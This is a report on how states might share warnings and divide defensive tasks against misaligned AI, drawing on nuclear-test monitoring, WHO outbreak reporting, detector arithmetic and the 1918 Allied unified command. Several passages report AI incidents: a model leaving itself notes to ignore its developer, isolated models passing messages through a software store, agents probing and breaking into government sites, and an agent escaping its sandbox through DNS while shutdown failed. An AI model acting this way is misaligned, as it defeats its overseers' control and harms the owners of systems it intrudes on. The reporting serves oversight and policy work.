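- **Efficiency:** Some equipment and skills are worth paying for only on a large scale, such as a machine that paints lines on streets.
- **Representation:** The people a decision affects should have a say in it. A city that discharges its sewage downstream gives its neighbors none, while a city of three million gives too many people a say in planning one playground.
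- **Local self-determination:** Residents should be able to choose their own services.

When these criteria conflict, it helps to separate paying for a service from producing it. Under the Lakewood Plan, which began in 1954, small cities near Los Angeles decided how much policing they wanted and bought it from the county at a set price per patrol car. Similarly, states could use a common budget to buy vaccines or software repairs from competing suppliers, without setting up a central laboratory.

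Later research supported the case against Gargantua. In *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*, Elinor Ostrom (2010) recalls comparing police departments that served similar neighborhoods. She and her colleagues never found a large department that provided direct services to citizens better than smaller ones in the same area. In 80 metropolitan areas, they also rarely found two departments providing the same service to the same people, so there was less duplication than critics had feared.

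### When many centers are not enough

Elinor Ostrom applied the idea to climate change. Many small and medium-sized groups cooperate to protect shared resources, although according to the standard theory, nobody will make costly cuts in emissions unless an outside authority forces them to. Groups are more likely to cooperate if their members understand the problem, know who else is involved, can learn to trust each other and benefit locally. Measures that cut emissions, such as better insulation, can also lower energy bills. By 2010, the mayors of 1,026 American cities had pledged to cut emissions.

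She did not think this made a global treaty unnecessary, and she listed several ways a polycentric system can fail. Some members free ride on the efforts of others. Factories may move to countries with weaker rules, and unqualified inspectors may approve projects that achieve little. Some firms apparently produced a waste gas mainly to earn credits for destroying it. AI developers could likewise move their training to the least strict country or do just enough to satisfy an unqualified inspector.

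Cooperation is easiest when everyone faces a similar risk. Fire departments near Los Angeles agreed to help each other because a large fire could start in any of their communities. Cooperating on pollution was harder because a city that regulated its factories put them at a disadvantage against factories elsewhere. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren conclude that when costs and benefits are uneven, an authority must be able to impose a decision, using sanctions if necessary.

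With misaligned AI, one careless laboratory can undo the precautions of all the others, because a thief or an escaped AI can choose the least protected target. Climate change mostly lacks this problem. Emissions cuts add up, so half the world's cities can achieve something useful even if the other half do nothing.

### How the freedom to leave restrains a center

Having several centers may also protect members from abuse, because unhappy members can switch to another center. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) models how far this protection goes. In its main example, a group of *m* members, including its leader, shares a fixed cost *κ* equally. If one member leaves, the leader's share rises by *κ*/[*m*(*m* − 1)]. This is a sixth of the total cost in a group of three but only a ninetieth in a group of ten, so the leader of a large group loses less if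 exploiting a member drives that member away.

The threat of one member leaving deters exploitation only if

*m*(*m* − 1) ≤ *ακδ*^*L* / [*d*(1 − *δ*^*L*)].

Here *α* is the chance that an exploited member notices and leaves, *d* is what the leader gains per round by exploiting that member, *δ* is the chance that play continues after each round, and *L* is the number of rounds before anyone can leave. With *α* and *κ* at 1, *d* at 0.4, *δ* at 0.99 and *L* at 5, the largest group the threat can protect has seven members. Thirty people who all wanted a leader would therefore need at least five groups. If members had to wait 20 rounds before they could leave, the largest protected group would have three members.

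The paper also reports ten simulations, each with 30 AI agents running the model GPT-6 Luna. At least two groups of a suitable size existed in 117 of the 200 periods, but the groups kept growing, breaking up and forming again. Leaders took about 92% of the gains from cooperation when the agents started out independent and 104% when all 30 started under one leader, so followers in the second case were worse off than if they had stayed alone. Exploited members always left, but leaders could often replace them. In the same situations, the larger GPT-6 Sol chose to start new exploitation 42% of the time, compared with 32% for Luna, and its explanations relied more on finding replacements.

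So having many centers helps only if a center loses something when a member leaves. If states can leave a warning network, its managers have a reason to treat them fairly. But states cannot be free to leave an enforcer, because violators would do so. An enforcer therefore needs other checks, such as courts and control over its budget.

### The two-part test of subsidiarity

Subsidiarity is the principle that a task should go to a higher level only if lower levels cannot do it adequately. Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union (1992) applies this principle to areas where the Union does not have exclusive power. The Union may act there only if member states cannot sufficiently achieve the objective themselves and the Union can achieve it better because of the action's scale or effects.

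A task can pass the first part and fail the second. For example, separate states may be unable to find a secret AI project, but a world agency with no right to inspect buildings would not find it either. Article 5(4) adds that the Union must do no more than its objectives require. By that standard, an agency that had to inspect data centers would not also need to own them.

How well the test works depends on who applies it. The European Parliament's *The principle of subsidiarity* explains that national parliaments have eight weeks to object to a proposed law. If their objections reach a third of the available votes, the institution that proposed the law must review it. This has happened three times, and the European Commission withdrew its proposal only once. A Parliament working paper from 2021 found that the EU's Court of Justice had never struck down a measure for breaching subsidiarity.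 Legislators may simply have respected the principle, but the paper points to possible political bias and suggests a separate chamber made up of the presidents of national constitutional courts.

Power may also be hard to return to lower levels once it is centralized. In areas that the Union shares with its members, the members can legislate only where the Union has not. Someone independent should therefore repeat the test from time to time, so that a defense authority does not decide for itself whether it is still needed.

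Subsidiarity also doesn't account for how much harm each level could do with the powers a job requires, only for how well it would do the job. In defense, the potential for harm can matter as much as competence.

### Hamilton and Brutus on the power of defense

In December 1787, as New Yorkers debated whether to ratify the proposed US Constitution, Alexander Hamilton argued in *Federalist No. 23* that the federal government's powers to raise, direct and pay for armies should "exist without limitation". His reason was that nobody could foresee every danger or what it would take to meet it. Under the existing Confederation, Congress could require the states to supply men and money but had no effective way to make them comply, so Hamilton wanted federal laws to apply directly to individuals. He thought it absurd to make a government responsible for defense and deny it the means, though he accepted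 that people should examine the government's structure carefully and reject it if they could not trust it with these powers.

The following month, an opponent writing as Brutus attacked this kind of reasoning. *Brutus 8* argued that the powers to tax, borrow and raise armies had to be judged together, because together they gave the federal government control over "all the wealth and all the force of the union". *Brutus 10* warned that rulers might use an army to keep power they had seized, or that the army might overthrow the rulers, as Caesar's had in Rome. After the War of Independence, an anonymous writer had urged American officers to keep their weapons until they received justice. Brutus credited the country's escape from this danger largely to its patriotic commander, and thought it would be foolish to count on such luck again.

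Brutus accepted frontier garrisons, guards for arsenals and an army to meet a threatened invasion. But he wanted the Constitution to list these exceptions, and to require the consent of two thirds of Congress for any troops raised in peacetime. He doubted that state legislatures could restrain Congress, because they would have no legal way to block its decisions.

Hamilton won the main argument, because the Constitution put no limit on the size of the army, but it divided control over the army. Congress declares war and provides the money, the president commands, and the states kept their militias. According to the University of Louisville's *On Standing Armies and Militias*, the Federalists also pointed out that Congress could fund the army for only two years at a time. The army could grow as large as the danger required, but Congress would have to vote again to keep funding it.

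Both men's arguments apply to AI. Nobody can list everything a superintelligent adversary might do, which supports Hamilton's case for broad powers. But an AI defense force could turn on the authority that built it, much like the army Brutus feared. The American compromise may not work as well for AI. Soldiers need pay and food, so legislators can restrain an army by refusing to fund it. A project whose AI had automated most of the economy might not need anyone's money. To restrain such a project, its members would have to keep control of something it could not yet make for itself, such as chips.

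### One global institution or many

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the history of trade, environmental and other international agreements to compare a single global AI institution with many separate ones on six criteria.

A centralized institution can have more political power and be more efficient than several separate ones. The World Trade Organization is so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures that might conflict with its rules. Dividing responsibility among institutions can produce contradictory policies. For years the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of chemicals that are powerful greenhouse gases. A single institution is also cheaper to take part in and to staff. Poorer states and civil society groups can't send people to every meeting, and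 separate bodies each have to hire scarce machine-learning experts.

However, central institutions are slow to create and can be brittle. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The negotiations that began in 1986 took 91 months to produce a 38% cut among 125 parties. That is about five times as long as the 18-month AI takeoff in Gan's model with three racing labs. An established institution may adapt badly to new problems, and lobbyists have only one body to win over. But a patchwork of institutions is also open to influence by powerful actors, who can afford to send representatives to every forum.

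A central institution also has to choose between wide membership and strict rules. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without Senate approval. This problem may be worse for AI, because the leading states are among those most likely to reject strict rules.

The last two criteria, forum shopping and policy coordination, could favor either one central institution or several separate ones. With several forums, states that dislike the rules in one can move the issue to a weaker one, but campaigners can also escape a deadlock by taking the issue to a new forum, as they did with the ban on landmines. A single institution makes it easier to keep policies consistent, but separate ones sometimes coordinate by themselves. Many trade agreements came together in the WTO, though this took decades.

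Cihon and colleagues conclude that an institution's design matters greatly and that a bad central body could be worse than fragmentation, because it might block better efforts. They recommend watching whether existing institutions conflict, coordinate and fill gaps.

Later studies suggest that those institutions are not organized well enough for defense. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) cites an analysis of over a hundred institutions that found no hierarchy among them and only a weak division of labor. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) describes international responses to AI as fragmented and overwhelmingly non-binding. Even so, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), some researchers think binding agreements are infeasible in the near future and prefer to strengthen the existing patchwork.

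*From Firms to Computation* (2025) gives two reasons to prefer many centers of decision-making to one: they can experiment with different rules, and capturing all of them is harder than capturing one. But vetoes that protect against capture can also delay an urgent response. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that overlapping institutions can govern commercial AI but not strategic AI, where rival military blocs pursue opposing aims. Defense against misaligned AI would involve both kinds, because the dangerous system might belong to a company or an army.

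A mixed arrangement seems more promising. In *The concentration of power in AI labs*, Belshaw quotes the writer Alex Chalmers, who would let professional bodies, universities and open-source communities govern most uses of AI in their own fields. Chalmers thinks a few problems, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the security of the most advanced models' weights, need coordination by or between states.

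### Dividing the five tasks

The table applies the two-part test to each task and adds the harm that abuse could do. Cross-border effects and the harm from one weak member mainly help show whether states can do the task adequately alone. The speed a task requires helps show whether a center would do it better. The ratings are reasoned judgments, and someone with different views about AI could reasonably rate the tasks differently.

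| Task | Cross-border effects | Speed needed | Harm from one weak member | Harm from abuse | Suggested arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | High | Hours | Moderate, if others can notice what it misses | Low for sharing warnings, high for mass surveillance | Many independent detectors with a shared warning network |
| Directing the response | High | Minutes to hours | High | High, but lower if command is temporary | National responses under a common plan, with temporary joint command if needed |
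| Building defensive capability | Moderate to high | Months to years, faster in an emergency | Moderate | Low for vaccines and software repairs, high for tools that can also attack | Many producers with some shared funding |
| Enforcing rules | High | Hours to months | Very high | High | Common rules and inspections, with national enforcement and a narrow central backup |
| Developing advanced AI | Very high | Low, since delay can improve safety | Very high | Very high | Several developers under common limits |

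Detecting threats and building defenses require the least central power. A state can look for dangerous systems on its own territory but may not recognize an attack spread across many countries, so it needs warnings from other states, though it can keep control of its own detectors. Different producers can try different defenses, although states may have to help a poorer neighbor whose unprotected computers or population would put everyone at risk.

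Whether to centralize command of the response is less clear. If an attack takes minutes, a council won't have time to vote, but distant commanders may not understand what is happening in each country. States could agree in advance on what each will do automatically. They could also place some forces under a coalition commander for a limited time when their actions must be coordinated.

The case for a standing central body is strongest for enforcement. A government may protect a reckless company because it is a national champion, so other states cannot rely on national enforcement alone. A central body would do better only if it could act against a powerful state. If it could not, it would fail the second part of the test, and its powers would mostly threaten weaker members. An effective body could have a list of permitted actions in the style of Brutus, such as cutting off a confirmed violator's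 compute, and need a supermajority vote for anything further.

For the development of advanced AI, reducing one of the two kinds of harm in the table can increase the other. Allowing only one developer would reduce the risk that a careless developer endangers everyone, but that one developer could dominate everyone else. Allowing several developers under common limits seems better as long as inspectors can bring the weakest one up to an adequate standard. If they can't, and one misaligned system would be enough to destroy humanity, having several developers is too dangerous. Governments would then have to choose between allowing one developer and allowing none. A ban would avoid giving anyone a monopoly, but it would require even more reliable enforcement.

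Even a cautious division of tasks could fail if one organization acquired several of them, so their powers should be judged together, as Brutus advised. An agency that received every warning, inspected every data center and could cut off compute would already be very powerful, and with its own advanced AI, it could become impossible to control. States should give these tasks to separate bodies, with different staff and budgets, even if that slows the defense somewhat.

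## Shared early warning with separate national responses

States can share what they know about a danger and still decide separately what to do about it. This is the simplest kind of federated design, an arrangement in which members share some tasks under common rules but keep the other tasks and the power to refuse. When a sensor picks up something unusual, its operator reports it. Analysts compare the report with others and alert every member if the danger looks real. Each government then decides whether to believe the alert and how to respond with its own police, hospitals or engineers.

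A failure at any step can make the others useless. If each of the six steps works 90% of the time, independently of the others, a danger leads to a response only about 53% of the time (0.9^6). Two international networks, one for detecting nuclear tests and one for detecting disease, have run long enough to show which steps tend to fail.

### Monitoring nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, prohibits all nuclear explosions. The plan for its monitoring network calls for 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, and about nine tenths of them are complete. The stations use four methods:

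- 170 seismic stations record vibrations in the ground.
- 11 hydroacoustic stations listen for sound in the oceans.
- 60 infrasound stations pick up very low-frequency sound in the air.
- 80 radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles, and about half of them are also meant to detect radioactive gases such as xenon.

The stations send their data to a center in Vienna, where computers produce a first list of events within about two hours and analysts later correct it. The center estimates where and when an event happened and how large it was. Under the treaty, only states may judge whether it was a nuclear test. They can obtain both the raw data and the center's analysis, so a government that distrusts the analysis can repeat it. The center therefore has very little power to abuse.

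The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests between 2006 and 2017. More than 20 seismic stations recorded the first, although its yield was less than a kiloton and much of the network did not exist yet. Seismic data can distinguish an explosion from an earthquake, but only radioactive traces prove that the explosion was nuclear. Two weeks after the first test, a station in northern Canada found xenon that matched the explosion. The network found no xenon after the 2009 test, and took 55 days to find any after the 2013 test. The United Nations Security Council tightened sanctions 18 days after the 2009 test without waiting for such proof, although its decision was easier because North Korea had announced the test.

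The network's main weakness is that each station depends on its host country. In August 2019, an explosion at a Russian missile-testing site killed several people, and within days at least four Russian radionuclide stations stopped sending data. A Russian official said that sharing the data was voluntary. The stations later resumed sending data, and stations elsewhere had kept working, so the gap mostly drew attention to the accident. A network with only one or two stations in the region could have missed the accident.

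The treaty is still not in force because it lacks ratification from nine of the 44 required states, including Russia, which withdrew its ratification. Until it is in force, the organization cannot send inspectors to a suspicious site. Even then, each inspection would need the votes of 30 of the 51 members of its executive council. Governments have shared sensor data for decades without agreeing to binding inspections. A warning network for AI might also be possible long before a treaty that limits AI development.

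### Reporting outbreaks

Seismic stations do not need a government to admit anything. The World Health Organization (WHO) depends much more on governments to report on themselves. Its International Health Regulations took effect in their present form in 2007 and came to cover 196 states. Each state must assess a worrying event within 48 hours, and must notify WHO within another 24 hours if the answer to at least two of these questions is yes:

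- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

Governments must always notify WHO of cases of a few diseases, such as smallpox and new types of human influenza. WHO can also follow up press reports and rumors, and the government then has 24 hours to give a first reply. If the danger is great enough, WHO's director-general declares an international emergency and recommends what states should do, but the recommendations are not binding. WHO cannot enter a country without its consent or fine a government that hides an outbreak.

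WHO has also coordinated an influenza network since 1952. About 150 national laboratories in some 130 countries collect samples and send unusual ones to a few specialized centers. Twice a year, experts use the results to recommend which strains vaccines should contain, but national regulators decide which vaccines to allow.

The system worked quickly in 2009. American laboratories identified a new influenza virus in two children in California in mid-April, the United States notified WHO on April 18, and WHO declared an emergency a week later.

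Shared early warning worked badly during the West African Ebola outbreak, which probably began in Guinea in December 2013. Nobody identified the disease until March 2014, and WHO waited until August to declare an emergency. More than 11,000 people died. The first report of COVID-19 was also late, and the response was delayed even more. WHO learned of the outbreak on December 31, 2019, from a public notice by Wuhan's health authorities, without a formal notification from the Chinese government. It declared an emergency on January 30, 2020, but many governments then did little for weeks. An independent panel that reviewed the pandemic for WHO's members called February 2020 a lost month.

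Governments have reasons to report late. After South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, many countries banned flights from southern Africa. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because foreign companies used them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. A 2011 agreement partly solved that problem by requiring manufacturers that use the influenza network to contribute money and promise some of their pandemic products to WHO.

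AI developers have similar incentives not to report problems. In June 2026, a report about one weakness in Fable's safeguards led to export controls that cut off all the model's users. Any company that remembers this will hesitate to report its own weaknesses. A warning network would need to offer something in return, such as technical help or some legal protection for prompt reports. Members can also leave if they think they get too little from the network. The United States gave notice in January 2025 that it would withdraw from the WHO.

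### The arithmetic of pooling

Suppose three organizations watch for dangerous AI activity. In a week with a real event, each has a 60% chance of noticing it. In a quiet week, each has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. If they work independently and any one of them can trigger an alert, the network misses an event only when all three do, so it catches 93.6% of events (1 − 0.4^3). But the chance of a false alarm in a quiet week also rises, from 5% to about 14.3% (1 − 0.95^3).

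The network could instead require two of the three detectors to agree. It would then catch 3 × 0.6^2 × 0.4 + 0.6^3, or 64.8%, of events, and the false alarm rate would fall to about 0.7%. Both figures are better than a single detector's. The last column of the table assumes that a real event occurs in one week out of a hundred.

| Rule for an alert | Real events caught | False alarms per quiet week | Chance that an alert is real |
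|---|---|---|---|
| One detector working alone | 60% | 5% | 11% |
| Any one of three | 93.6% | 14.3% | 6% |
| Two of three | 64.8% | 0.7% | 47% |
| All three | 21.6% | 0.01% | 95% |

If any one detector can trigger an alert, the network has about seven false alarms a year. Requiring two of three detectors to agree reduces this to about one every two and a half years, but the network then misses more than a third of real events.

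The better rule depends on what people do when they receive an alert. A precaution is worth taking if the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the chance that the alert is real, is greater than the expense and disruption it would cause. At a 6% chance, it makes sense to save extra records or call in the night shift, but probably not to shut down a country's data centers. The same precaution can also be more disruptive in one country than in another. A state whose hospitals could safely disconnect from the internet for a day might act on a single detector's report, while a neighbor waited for a second. A network that shares the underlying reports allows both responses, whereas a central authority would have to choose one threshold for everybody.

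The figures depend heavily on the detectors missing events independently of one another. Suppose that a fifth of events are invisible to all three detectors because they use the same method, and that each catches 75% of the rest. Each detector still catches 60% overall, but the three together now catch only about 79%, and adding more detectors of the same kind could never raise that above 80%. The test-ban network reduces this problem by using four physical methods. AI monitors could easily share a blind spot if they were all copies of one model or all relied on the watched system's written account of its reasoning. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have found that such accounts do not always reflect a model's real motives (Fortune, 2026).

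### What counts as a signal from AI

A misaligned AI system leaves no distinctive trace like the radioactive xenon from a nuclear test. Most signals are ordinary computer activity that is suspicious only in context. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes six incidents that OpenAI disclosed on September 16, 2026. In one, an unreleased model kept summaries for its own later use and wrote instructions in them to ignore its developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. In another, models that were supposed to be isolated from each other used an internal software store as a message board. In other incidents, models hid mistakes, looked for leaked passwords or uploaded files to public websites.

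The developer is in the best position to notice this behavior, because it has the model's reasoning and a record of everything the model did. The owner of a website sees only the requests that reach it, which may look like any other automated traffic. Defensive AI could help with detection. *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) proposes systems that learn what normal activity looks like in a power grid or a laboratory and flag departures from it, much as banks already detect fraud. Outside researchers can sometimes find traces in public archives, usually much later.

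Pooling observations matters because no single observer sees everything. Strange website traffic that seems like a nuisance to one agency suggests a common source when a dozen agencies see it.

### Agents on government websites

On June 17, 2026, AI agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website, including a crude, failed attempt to break in. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the episode from a Portuguese web archive's records. The agents seem to have been looking for school statistics to answer a question in a standard search test, and nobody appears to have asked them to hack anything. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag that began with "oai".

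Transluce, the independent research laboratory that published the investigation, told the department about the event on September 25, 100 days after it happened. Transluce had also found unusual activity on websites of the White House, several other federal departments and agencies, five American states and Canada's national archive, but could not confidently link all of this activity to OpenAI.

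OpenAI disclosed on the same day that its agents had visited two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, and had collected data from the Census Bureau. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the company found no use of stolen credentials and no access to private information, and that the Department of Education found no effect on its systems. The direct harm was therefore small. But the activity had begun months before the disclosure, so agents that meant harm would also have had months to act.

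In a more serious case, an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June, according to Görgen's critical essay *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (2026). OpenAI learned of this in August but told the Australian government only on September 10, through a public mailbox. Six days later, it left the case off its list of incidents. WHO's rules give a government at most three days to assess and report a comparable outbreak.

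### An alert that did not stop the model

OpenAI had already tightened its procedures after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It paused training for two weeks and introduced automated monitors, which Fortune says should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff could not confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false, they had to pause the run.

The new system was soon tested, on September 20, when an agent in training found a way to send messages to the internet. The agent was working on a search task with an offline copy of the web, and it used the service that translates website names into numerical addresses to question a public chatbot. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another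 two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports that the shutdown failed.

In this case the detector worked but the response failed. OpenAI's safety argument had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company stopped the affected run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) concludes that the improvements made after the Hugging Face attack had not been enough. Training resumed on October 1, after 11 days, with live internet access blocked, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

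OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system the company has since built to stop its models. The system tracks every job that runs a model on the company's research computers and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. If the system breaks down, the models stop too, so a failure like the one in September should now end the run instead of prolonging it.

This mainly speeds up the last step. If monitors took 15 minutes to raise an alarm and staff used the full half hour to consider it, the model would still run for about 46 minutes, compared with about 165 minutes in September. Most of the remaining delay would come from staff deciding what to do, so automatically pausing the model while they investigate may be safer, even if most alarms are false. A halt system also covers only the company's own computers, so if a model had copied its weights elsewhere, other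 organizations would need a warning before they could act.

### Who must warn whom

OpenAI published its account of the September 20 escape after five business days. That met the target in its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, announced four days before the escape. Under the framework, employees may flag suspected cases. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, but complex cases may take longer. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company was disclosing cases voluntarily because the industry had no common standard for doing so.

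Some laws require AI developers to report safety incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a shorter reporting deadline than California's law. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice adds specific deadlines. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under the EU law, includes procedures for sorting incidents and reporting them externally.

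| Scheme | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| WHO regulations | Governments to WHO | 24 hours after assessing the event |
| New York law | Developers to the state | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Developers to the EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California law | Developers to the state | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| OpenAI's framework | OpenAI to the public | 6 or 12 business days, longer for complex cases |

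The definition of a reportable incident matters as much as the deadline for reporting it. California's law mostly covers incidents that kill or injure people, or could lead to a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A failed attempt to break into a website with school statistics would probably not qualify, though a warning network needs early signs like this. WHO's four questions are better suited to early warning because an event can qualify before anyone knows how much harm it will do.

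These laws also do not create an international network, so a report to California's emergency office does not automatically reach Canberra or Beijing. The closest thing to one is the network of AI safety institutes that nine countries and the European Union launched in 2024. These institutes are government organizations that test advanced models. They have run joint tests and compared methods, so they have experts who could understand a technical warning. But the members founded the network for research, without requiring each other to report incidents or gaining a right to see companies' records, and China was not among the founders.

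AI companies share some information with each other. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed in 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a form on which companies describe their safety practices, includes a question about whether they use incident reports from other organizations. Such exchanges help the participants, but a government or hospital outside the group may not receive any of the information.

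The White House accord of September 2026 does little to fill the gap. Görgen points out that the auditors' reports go to a committee and not to any public authority. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, says this committee is each company's own board. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also plan an industry standards body that would define how to report incidents. Görgen objects that companies that disclosed their own incidents late should not write these rules. But these companies know best which signals are useful, so they could help with the technical definitions while governments set the deadlines and receive the reports.

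An international center for AI warnings could be small. It would collect reports from developers, victims and researchers, look for patterns and share the results with all members, but it would have no power to give orders. Each state would still decide on its own response, consistent with subsidiarity. Some incidents would still go unreported, so independent searches like Transluce's would remain necessary, just as WHO needs press reports and rumors to learn of unreported outbreaks.

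### Warning too many people, or too few

A warning about a weakness can also help an attacker. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) describes a case involving PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites. Researchers found several bugs in the language in 2024, but the bugs stayed unrepaired because nobody could exploit them. In 2026, a team at the security company Calif used AI to turn such bugs into working attacks that could take over a large share of the web. The team privately told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, and the foundation prepared repairs for release on October 21.

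News of the flaws leaked a day early, so attackers knew what to look for before website owners had a patch to install (Poireault, 2026, *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*). The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites. Even after the patch came out, operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the patch and how to tell whether it had worked, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

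*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attack to October 17, three days before the leak. Either information about the flaws had got out earlier or someone had found them independently. Large-scale attempts began only after the patches came out, which is common because a published patch also reveals what was wrong.

Accounts of the damage differ. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, describes attacks ravaging servers, while Whittaker thinks the world largely averted a wave of mass hacking. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. Limited damage would not prove that it did, because the emergency measures may have prevented more.

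A secret is harder to keep when more people know it. If each recipient of a confidential warning has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 18% with 20 recipients and 63% with 100. A network that sent every technical detail to 190 governments would almost certainly leak some of those details. But the PHP case illustrates that telling too few people can also be a mistake. The small group that knew about the bugs in 2024 considered them harmless, and a wider group might have noticed the danger sooner or insisted on a repair anyway.

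A warning network can reduce both risks by separating the alert from the details. Every member could learn at once that a danger exists, how serious it seems and which systems to watch or disconnect. The full description would go first to the people who can repair the flaw, then to the operators of hospitals, power grids and other critical systems, and finally to everyone else, together with the repair. If attacks have already begun, as they had by October 17, the network should shorten these stages, because secrecy then mostly keeps information from defenders.

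## Unified military command among sovereign states

Governments that share a warning can still each respond as they like, but some responses work only if governments act together. If a misaligned AI is running in ten countries and those countries disconnect their networks at different times, it can keep moving to networks that are still connected. Armies face a similar problem, and their usual answer is unity of command, the placing of all forces in an operation under one responsible commander.

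Governments dislike unified command because an army that obeys a foreign general may not be available when its own country needs it. They have still lent forces to foreign commanders many times in the past century, usually without losing control of those forces.

### Two armies with two plans

When Britain sent its army to France in August 1914, the war secretary, Lord Kitchener, told its commander, Sir John French, that his command was "entirely an independent one". Britain had few trained soldiers and could not quickly replace them. The French commander, Joseph Joffre, believed he could command every Allied soldier in the theater. *Practice Makes Perfect for Battlefield Coalitions* (Cappella Zielinski and Grauer, 2022) describes how Joffre had to visit British headquarters repeatedly to plead for help before the Battle of the Marne, and how this delay gave the Germans more time to prepare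 their defenses. Sir John put himself under Joffre for the battle and took back his independence afterward.

In 1917, the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, tried to place Douglas Haig, the British commander on the Western Front, under French direction. Haig and many other British generals considered resigning (Neiberg, 2021, *Coalition Warfare*). That November the Allies set up a Supreme War Council of politicians with military advisers. The council wanted a common reserve that could go wherever the Germans broke through, but each army would have had to give up some divisions. Haig and the new French commander, Philippe Pétain, opposed the idea (DiDomenico, 2017, *The Rise and Fall of a Coalition*). British generals preferred an agreement that the two armies would help each other if necessary.

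On March 21, 1918, the Germans attacked near the point where the British and French armies met, and advanced nearly 20 miles within three days. The British fell back toward the Channel ports and the French toward Paris. Each retreat protected something its own country badly needed, but together the retreats widened the gap the Germans were trying to open. In *Lloyd George on Foch's Appointment as Allied Supreme Commander, 30 March 1918*, the prime minister told the public that the enemy had "the incalculable advantage of fighting as one army".

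### Doullens and Beauvais

British and French leaders met at Doullens, near the front, on March 26. Lord Milner, the British government's representative, described the meeting in a memorandum that survives in *Charles E W Bean, Diaries, AWM38 3DRL 606/251/1*, the papers of an Australian war historian. An earlier idea was to make the French prime minister, Georges Clemenceau, the nominal commander, with General Ferdinand Foch as his adviser. Foch objected that Clemenceau would hear one thing from him and another from Pétain, so there would still be no unity. He wanted both governments to authorize him to get as much cooperation as possible out of their two commanders, but did not ask to command anything himself.

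The Doullens agreement made Foch responsible for coordinating the Allied armies on the Western Front. It required him to reach an understanding with their commanders and invited them to give him the information he needed, but it did not expressly give him the power to issue orders. Haig welcomed the agreement and proposed extending it from the British and French armies to all the Allied forces on that front. Haig told Milner that he would now be dealing with "a man and not a committee". Milner had no specific authority to sign the agreement, and his government approved it only afterwards.

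Eight days later, at Beauvais, the governments expanded Foch's authority. The agreement of April 3, reproduced in *Ferdinand Foch's Appointment as Allied Supreme Commander, 3 April 1918*, gave him the "strategic direction of military operations" and all the powers he needed to coordinate the armies. Broadly, he could decide where the Allies would attack or defend and where the reserves should go. The British, French and American commanders kept the tactical direction of their own armies, meaning how each army fought its part of the battle. A commander who thought Foch's instructions endangered his army could appeal to his own government, but the agreement did not settle whether he had to obey while he waited for an answer.

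The governments also kept the power to appoint and dismiss their own officers, which the agreement did not mention. In *Lloyd George on Foch's Appointment as Allied Supreme Commander, 9 April 1918*, the prime minister divided a supreme commander's work into strategy, tactics and administration, which included appointing and dismissing officers. He thought it almost impossible to give administration to a general from another country. Haig's career therefore still depended on the British government. Foch received the title of commander-in-chief of the Allied armies in France on April 14, according to *Abbeville Conference*.

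### Command by persuasion

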